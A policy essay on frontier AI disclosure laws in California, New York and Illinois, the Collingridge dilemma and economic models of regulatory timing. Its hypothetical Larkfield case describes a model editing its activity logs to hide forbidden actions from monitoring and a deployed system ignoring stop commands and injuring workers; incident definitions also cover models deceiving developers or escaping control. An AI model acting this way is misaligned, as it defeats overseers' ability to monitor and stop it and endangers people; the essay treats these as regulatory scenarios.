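# The speed of legislation on emerging AI risks and the role of disclosure duties

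## Frontier AI developers, disclosure duties and the disclosure-first approach

Frontier AI laws are safety laws for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. California enacted the first in the United States in September 2025, New York's governor signed a similar act that December, and Illinois has since approved its own. These laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report dangerous incidents to the state, but they mostly don't specify how safe a model has to be. Supporters of the Californian act saw it as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Calling it a first step implies that stronger rules will follow once the disclosures have shown which dangers are real.

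### What the terms mean

The term "frontier" originally described a model's abilities. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used it for highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. They admitted that this definition was too vague for a statute. Companies want to know before they start training a model whether a law will cover it, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. American legislators have mostly defined frontier models by computing power instead. Under the act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a **frontier model** is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained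 such a model or begun to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data or algorithms can also produce a leading model. The Californian act requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

**Catastrophic risk** has a narrower meaning in these laws than in conversation. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

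- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

This definition excludes mass unemployment and harms that kill people one at a time, however often they happen. The other current US bills use similar thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the think tank CSIS. The European Union also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

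A **disclosure duty** is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority, whereas a **binding safety rule** governs the product or the conduct itself. In food law, a requirement to list the ingredients on every jar is a disclosure duty, and a ban on a certain additive is a binding safety rule. Under the labelling requirement alone, the manufacturer can go on using the additive as long as the label lists it, and shoppers are safer only if somebody reads the label and acts on it.

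For AI, the equivalent of the label is typically a **safety framework**, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, together with **incident reports** to an authority when specified things go wrong. The equivalent of the ban would be a test that a model must pass before release, or a government licence like the one a drug company needs to sell a medicine. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each developer decides how demanding its framework is, so a company that promised little may well comply with the act.

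It also matters who reads the disclosures. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The usual proposed remedy is **independent verification**, in which an outside body assesses the developer's practices or models.

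### How a rule becomes law

In nearly every US state, a bill needs a legislator to introduce it, committees to pass it, a majority in each of two houses, and a governor who doesn't veto it. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes the steps in California. A new bill waits 30 days, goes through a policy committee and, if it costs money, a fiscal one, and then ordinarily needs the votes of 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members. If the second house amends the bill, the first has to agree. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Most new laws take effect on the following 1 January. An urgent one can take effect immediately, but it ordinarily needs two-thirds of each house to pass. SB 53 entered the legislature on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after it was introduced.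 Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also records this timetable. A more demanding bill from the same senator, SB 1047, had ended in a veto in September 2024.

Congress follows much the same route. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Legislative Process*, a bill must clear a committee and win the votes of 218 of 435 representatives, then clear another committee and win the votes of 51 of 100 senators. The two chambers must then agree on one text, which the president has ten days to sign or veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in December 2026 states were still acting without comprehensive federal AI legislation.

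A bill that completes this route becomes a statute. An **agency rule** is law that officials write under powers a statute has given them, and it binds people just as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, responds to them, and publishes a final rule that takes effect at least 30 days later. These steps alone are much faster than passing a statute, but White House review and court challenges can add time, and the agency can't begin until a legislature has given it the power. An **executive order** is a president's written directive. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president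 can generally revoke it.

**Preemption** occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, which the federal law explicitly states, from implied preemption, where Congress's intention is implicit in the law. The American disclosure duties on frontier developers are state laws, so a single federal statute could displace them.

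Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have a mixed record. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, which the order itself could not repeal. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

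### The argument for disclosure first

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for legislating in stages in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields could be one to two years away, and that it might act destructively on its own or help an unskilled attacker make a biological weapon. But he thinks the evidence can't yet show how likely these outcomes are. That uncertainty matters more for a law than for a company's own precautions, because a law imposes costs on firms that don't believe in the danger and might turn out to be right.

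Amodei's second worry is that detailed legislation might require tests that waste time and improve nothing, which he calls "safety theater", and that the resulting backlash would discredit later attempts to legislate. He cites Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, in which the company repeatedly found that it had drawn lines that seemed important in advance and looked silly afterwards. This shows how hard such rules are to draft, but a company can correct its policy in weeks. Legislatures could therefore either wait or write rules that are easy to amend.

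Amodei concludes that governments should begin with transparency laws, which would give a better sense of how likely and how severe the risks are. Later laws could then aim at "the precise and well-substantiated direction of risks", with strong rules if the evidence is strong enough to justify them. He adds that an honest search could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger, so these later laws aren't guaranteed.

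Amodei thought the second stage, targeted legislation, was closest for biological weapons, writing that the time for it "may be approaching soon". Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company runs filters to block such help, which account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, but nothing requires competitors to do the same. By Amodei's standard, then, a company's test results can count towards the case for a binding rule before any attack occurs.

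Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position. It sells frontier models, helped to craft the Californian and New York laws, and already published the kind of documents they require, so the laws place little extra burden on it and push rivals to match it. Amodei slightly overstates the effect of the $500 million threshold when he presents it as sparing smaller companies altogether. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Amodei's position changed in June 2026, but the January essay remains a clear statement of the **disclosure-first approach**, which is to enact disclosure duties now and binding safety rules when evidence makes particular risks clear.

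The idea is older than the essay. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier AI in 2023:

- processes for setting safety standards;
- registration and reporting requirements that give regulators visibility;
- mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards.

They thought governments could encourage standards and consider increasing visibility "today", but that licensing should wait for evidence of potential large-scale harm and for signs that other approaches were inadequate, because acting too early could lock in bad rules. They worried just as openly about moving too slowly.

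Their version differs from Amodei's in an important way, because they pictured a regulator with technical staff that would receive the information and perhaps have powers to act on it. Amodei relies on "future legislation", so each new rule has to get through a committee, two houses and a governor or president. The lighter first stage has also been easier to pass, whatever its merits as a way of learning. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

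### Five premises

The disclosure-first approach holds together only if five things are true.

1. **Early detailed rules are likely to miss the real risks.** If legislators could already write good rules, waiting would only cost time.
2. **Disclosure produces useful evidence.** Developers have to reveal things that outsiders didn't know and that a legislator could use.
3. **The evidence arrives before severe harm.** The *detection delay*, which is the time between a danger arising and lawmakers having usable evidence of it, has to be shorter than the time the danger takes to do its damage.
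4. **Legislatures then act in time.** The *legislative delay*, from that evidence to a law in force, has to fit into whatever time is left.
5. **Disclosure laws do not crowd out stronger ones.** The first step mustn't use up the political demand for a second, or harden into a federal ceiling that states can't exceed.

Premises 3 and 4 together mean that the approach works only when D + L < H, where D is the detection delay, L is the legislative delay, and H is the time from the danger arising to severe harm. The approach therefore fails if the legislature takes years to act on a danger that was detected early, or if a fast legislature first learns of the danger from the disaster.

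California's emergency services office must send the legislature annual summaries of the critical incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. A bill introduced that month, moving at the pace of SB 53, would take effect at the start of 2028. That is two years after Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, so this schedule leaves very little time to spare. The comparison is rough, because the forecast could be wrong, an urgency bill could move faster, and developers publish some risk assessments with each new model, well before any annual summary.

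The following sections test all five premises against the record. Two camps reject the disclosure-first approach. One wants binding rules immediately, and proposals in Congress range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The other wants no AI-specific duties. The White House came close to that view when it opposed a Utah bill that covered only frontier developers and capped penalties at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026).

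## Why it is hard to choose the moment to regulate a new technology

The disclosure-first approach is one answer to a problem that people debated long before frontier AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described it in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the **Collingridge dilemma**.

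### Why control gets harder

A technology becomes harder to control as people arrange their lives and businesses around it. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars with little disruption. By 1960 it would have had to move homes, shops and jobs, and overcome opposition from carmakers, oil companies and drivers. Collingridge thought the problem was worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

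Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake, and to keep several technical options open, rather than rely mainly on better forecasting. He also doubted that time alone would produce good evidence. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. When a few experts dominate a field, waiting may only let their errors become more entrenched.

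The historical record doesn't support the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma, that control always comes too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds many successes in about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Governments did make manufacturers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. It helped that the harm came from measurable pollutants, which scientists could study however new the engine was. The risks were harder to calculate in civil aviation and nuclear power, but there were fairly few facilities, competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict precautions, so engineers could build in several layers of protection.

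Regulators had more trouble where scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons. They also struggled where the danger depended on how people used a technology, or where the technology was hard to define. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group. It also qualifies the success stories by noting that catching up late works only if natural systems can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses in the meantime.

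Frontier AI is a mixed case. As in aviation, there are only a few developers. Scientists already understand how help with a biological weapon would cause harm, but nobody has experience of an AI system escaping its developer's control. On this record, lawmakers would probably find the biological risk easier to regulate. Amodei also thought targeted legislation was closest for that risk.

### The pacing problem

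The **pacing problem** is that technology moves faster than governance and regulation, according to a definition by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, quoted in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Marchant's book chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* argues that lawmaking and regulation may even be slowing down, because legislatures are often deadlocked and agencies find it harder to make rules. As a result, some technologies operate under obsolete rules and others under none.

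People often confuse the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma, but the two have different causes. The pacing problem comes from slow procedure, which lengthens the legislative delay. A legislature might take years to pass a rule even when it knows exactly which one it needs. The Collingridge dilemma comes from ignorance, which lengthens the detection delay. In a technology's early years, lawmakers don't know what to prohibit, and being able to pass laws overnight wouldn't change that. Entrenchment connects the two problems, because a technology that spreads while lawmakers are still learning about it gains defenders, who can then hold up the bill.

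In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, Thierer (2018), a critic of precautionary regulation, regards the dilemma as the pacing problem restated, with early control of new technologies as the implied solution. He also points out that Larry Downes, who described technology as changing exponentially and law as changing incrementally, mostly favoured the resulting gap. The two problems are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A disclosure duty can help lawmakers learn about a danger sooner, but it doesn't speed up the legislative procedure.

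Some legal scholars object that both ideas treat technology as something that develops by itself while society reacts. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law*, tests this assumption on the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones. If a technology's own features forced the law to change, the same invention should have led to the same sequence of legal changes in every country. Jones finds instead that the history is varied, messy and political. Kaminski and Jones, in *Constructing AI Speech*, apply the same approach to AI and stress how law shapes technology. Copyright law, for example, affects what data a company can train a model on. Critics made a related complaint about Collingridge, who replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional aspects.

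Over decades, governments are partly responsible for the speed of technological change they complain about, because they fund research, permit data centres and decide who pays for accidents. This influence matters less over the months between a warning and a statute, because even a legislature that helped to create an industry has to get a bill through its committees.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a legislature could pass a rule today or decide next year. If it waits, it may learn that the danger is imaginary or that a different rule would work better. A flawed rule passed now may be hard to undo. Economists call the ability to decide later an option, and it has value even when the rule looks worthwhile on today's evidence. But waiting also allows whatever harm the rule would have prevented during the year.

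This argument holds only if the legislature learns something while it waits and the rule is hard to undo. American food law shows how hard undoing a rule can be. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when such substances seemed rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the law, and Congress didn't update it until 1996.

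A mistaken rule doesn't have to last long. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), Calo, a law professor, describes Nevada's early law on driverless cars. Legislators had written it around Google's prototype, so it covered any car in which a computer did what a driver would normally do. Luxury carmakers then realised that self-parking and adaptive cruise control would require a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law and started again within a year, which limited the harm from the poor drafting. A legislature that corrects its errors quickly therefore gains less by waiting to regulate.

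When a technology could cause irreversible harm, the wish to keep options open becomes a reason to regulate early. A legislature can repeal a precaution that proves unnecessary, but it can't bring back people who died because there was no precaution, and a developer can't recall model files that others have already copied. Advocates and opponents of early regulation can therefore both want to keep options open and still disagree about whether regulating too early or too late would be harder to reverse.

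Opponents fairly reply that early rules can also do lasting damage. The companies that were never founded are hard to count, and a poor rule may help incumbents keep rivals out long after its repeal. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for restraint, on the grounds that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the same dilemma but favour starting now to build governments' capacity to regulate, because AI capabilities advance in months and the chance to regulate may have passed by the time the evidence is complete. This is close to Collingridge's own advice, since it aims to make later decisions easier without settling them in advance.

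### What the economic models find

Two economic models of AI adoption make these trade-offs explicit. They analyze how fast society should adopt a risky technology, which is a slightly different question from when to pass a law, but the answers to both depend on the same considerations.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives at a random time and does damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

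A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster occurs. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually slow at first and faster once the technology has a long safe record. In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, with an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. Learning is slow on these assumptions, since 20 years without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only to about 8%.

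If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly here because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up only a small share of benefits that keep growing for a very long time. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this, but a government would need detailed information to set them. A temporary ban in only the most dangerous sectors is a blunter policy, but in the model it can also improve on no regulation. This gives some theoretical support to crude early rules, provided the government knows roughly which uses are the most dangerous.

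This argument depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns about a technology's harms at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through real use. In the learning-by-doing version of Gans's two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

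Whether a government should allow a risky technology can depend on whether society can later stop using it. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 3 in each. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a cautious government would refuse. But full adoption in the first period also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, society stops using it. If it isn't, society enjoys the benefit again in the second period. With a 60% chance that the technology is harmless, and future benefits counted at 90% of present ones, this adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The total is then +0.34, and the government should allow the technology despite the expected loss in the first period. If nobody can reverse adoption, however, society cannot act on what it learns, and the total falls to −0.38.

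The table gives Gans's general results relative to a world in which nobody can learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on current evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How society learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

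The two papers therefore agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume that learning happens in the laboratory and that adoption is partly irreversible. Gans argues for speed by changing the assumption about learning, and his argument is strongest when adoption can also be reversed.

Which assumptions fit depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, and argues that laboratories are poor at predicting effects that depend on how people behave. For example, nobody could have measured a chatbot's effect on schools without letting pupils use it. For the catastrophic risks covered by frontier AI laws, Acemoglu and Lensman's caution seems the better guide, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen before releasing it, and a successful attack can't be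 undone. In another paper, Gans finds that legal tools used after the event, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. These tools would work less well for catastrophic risks, since a company can't pay more than it owns, however many people it has harmed.

Both models also leave out the legislature. Once the danger is known, the government in each model abandons the technology wherever it still can, without passing a bill. Real governments have to legislate first, and a technology that could still be withdrawn stays in use until they finish.

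### An illustrative example of delay

A simple calculation can include the missing delay, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. The earlier condition, D + L < H, treated the time to severe harm, H, as known. This example instead assumes that once a dangerous capability exists, harm occurs at random at a constant rate of h = 0.02 per month, which is about a 2% chance each month. Lawmakers have usable evidence after D months, and a law that removes the danger completely comes into force L months later.

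The chance of getting through each month safely is about 98%, and these chances multiply. The chance that harm strikes before the law applies is therefore

1 − e^(−h(D + L)).

The table compares detection delays of six months and one month, for a slow legislature and a quick one. The bottom row adds a crude early rule that is already in force when the capability appears and halves h until the proper law arrives.

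| | Legislative delay of 24 months | Legislative delay of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after 6 months | 45.1% | 16.5% |
| Detection after 1 month | 39.3% | 7.7% |
| Detection after 1 month, plus a crude early rule | 22.1% | 3.9% |

Disclosure that reveals the danger five months sooner cuts the risk by about an eighth where the legislature takes two years to act, and by more than half where it takes three months. The difference is smaller in percentage points, with reductions of 5.8 and 8.8 points respectively. By both measures, early warning helps more where legislatures are quick, because people gain little from learning of a danger if they remain exposed to it for another two years.

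The crude rule helps most when the legislature is slow. With a 24-month delay, halving h lowers the risk over 25 months from 39.3% to 22.1%. To match the benefit of detecting the danger five months sooner, a rule would need to reduce h by only a sixth with the slow legislature, but by five-ninths with the quick one. But lawmakers have to pass such a rule before they have good evidence, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

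The calculation makes the crude rule look better than it is because it ignores the rule's downsides. A rule has downsides even if the dangerous capability never appears, and they can be large. Gans cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. A full comparison would weigh these downsides against the harm avoided, and the answer would depend heavily on how bad that harm could be.

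It also undervalues disclosure, because it counts it only as a warning to lawmakers. A company that has to publish its safety practices may improve them to avoid embarrassment, which would lower h without any new law. If publicity reduced h by a tenth, the 39.3% figure would fall to 36.2% and the 7.7% figure to 6.9%. Disclosure is therefore more useful as a deterrent when the legislature is slow, even though it is less useful as a warning.

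## What the disclosure laws require

How well disclosure works as a warning or deterrent depends on what companies must reveal and who sees it. California's SB 53, much of whose wording New York and Illinois later copied, requires developers to publish some information on their websites and send some confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Other information may come from employees.

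### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

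The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but it doesn't have to meet any standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (11 September 2025) explains that developers only have to state whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. One of the ten topics is the use of outside assessors, and on that reading a company that uses none could comply by saying so. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

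The second public document is the **transparency report**, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to provide basic product information, such as the release date, a way to contact the company, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with new models.

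The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued that these requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). If so, the act mainly extends disclosure to less open companies and prevents any company from quietly abandoning it. The legislature pointed to the first of these needs when it found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

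Developers can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't require them to routinely send that version to any official. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

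### What only the state sees

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The act's definition of deployment covers only making a model available to third parties, so internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

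The public can't read these summaries, even through a public records request. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments on their websites, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern has some merit, since an assessment that explains how a model evaded its monitors would be useful to an attacker.

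AGORA's text of the act lets officials send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature whenever they choose, but it has no express provision for sending the internal-use summaries. The annual report to legislators doesn't have to cover them either. This gap matters for the disclosure-first approach, under which lawmakers need evidence about the newest models, because the summaries are California's best official source of that evidence.

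### When something goes wrong

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

The statute defines four kinds of incident. The table compares the conditions for each in July 2025 with those in the final act. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

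| Event | Condition in the July 2025 bill | Condition in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | None | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | Harm results |
| Someone loses control of a model | It causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | It causes death or bodily injury |
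| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under the final act, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it unless somebody got hurt. That is a strange result for a law meant to give early warning, because the theft creates the danger and any injury might come much later.

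The definition of catastrophic risk also changed. In July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The act covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model at each step falls outside that category, however much damage it does. Another change broadened the definition by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

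Three of the four kinds of incident become reportable only after harm has occurred, which fits poorly with an approach that relies on early evidence. These reports can still be useful, since a loss of control that injures one person could warn of something much worse. But deception is the only kind that a developer might have to report before anyone is hurt, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. Most of the early warning therefore has to come from the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries.

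The Assembly committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns. A defender of the change could add that large companies face constant intrusion attempts, so a small state office might miss the important report among hundreds of trivial ones. That would justify leaving out minor intrusions, but it's hard to see how it would justify leaving out the theft of a complete frontier model.

### Enforcement, whistleblowers and updates

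The maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. The act doesn't make anyone liable for the harm itself, as the California State Senate pointed out in a press release about the bill.

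One late change strengthened the framework requirement. The July version required a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework. The final act added "comply with", so a developer that breaks its own framework can face the same penalty as one that never published it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which is a known weakness of laws that enforce voluntary commitments, but it also lets the attorney general check a developer's conduct against its written framework.

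Under an earlier version of the bill, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review the reports, investigate, and enforce the rest of the bill, according to the Senate analysis.

Employees provide a partial check on what companies choose to report. The act protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the employer may not retaliate against them for reporting this to the attorney general or a federal authority. In court, an employee has to show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence,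 that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a gap, because much dangerous conduct in this field is legal. Contractors lost their protection when the bill was amended, although outside testers may know more about a model's dangerous abilities than most employees do.

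The legislature also dropped a provision from the July version of the bill that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. If better algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the department can recommend covering it, but the legislature will have to pass another bill to do so.

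### One model from training to release

An imaginary company, Larkfield, shows how these duties fit together. It's based in San Francisco, had revenue of $2 billion in 2025 and has trained frontier models before, so its safety framework is already online.

In February 2026 Larkfield starts a training run that will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't have to notify anybody. By May the model is good enough for Larkfield's engineers to use for their own programming. The safety team assesses whether the model could get around the company's monitoring. Larkfield sends a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services at the end of June, but the public doesn't know that the model exists.

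On 3 July the engineers discover that the model has been editing its activity logs to hide forbidden actions from the monitoring software. Larkfield must decide whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, a report is due by 18 July. If Larkfield decides it doesn't, no report is due, though a member of the safety team who reasonably believes the danger is specific and substantial can take the matter to the attorney general.

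Larkfield releases the model on 1 September and publishes its transparency report the same day. No official has to approve the release or read the report first. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, but the list of required contents doesn't include incidents, so Larkfield can leave out the episode with the logs unless the omission would make one of its statements misleading.

Two weeks later an intruder copies the weights. Nobody is hurt, and Larkfield does not have to file an incident report. Then, on 20 October, a customer's warehouse system running the model ignores commands to stop and injures two workers. If this amounts to a loss of control, Larkfield has until 4 November to report it, and only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the system still threatens people's lives. The Office of Emergency Services may forward the report to the legislature. If it doesn't,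 legislators will see the incident only as part of the anonymised totals in the annual report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The original had also used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

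The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets out the amended act, which defines critical safety incidents exactly as California does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, uses the same definition. Concessions that California's legislators made to opponents of their own bill in the summer of 2025 have therefore spread to two other states, and none of the three laws would require the theft of Larkfield's model to be reported.

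New York's law improves on California's in several respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and large developers pay for the office. They must also file a statement naming their main owners before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. Most usefully, it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation. If the incident definition misses important events, New York could probably demand information about them without a new statute.

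Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate's version, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

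An audit of this kind tests whether a company kept its promises, not whether its model is safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the standards as the companies' own, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Still, the audit addresses the objection that nobody outside the company can check its statements. California and New York both considered audit requirements and dropped them. California's would not have begun until 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow.

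### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models more heavily. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. If Larkfield planned to sell its model in Europe, it would therefore have had to notify the Commission around the start of training.

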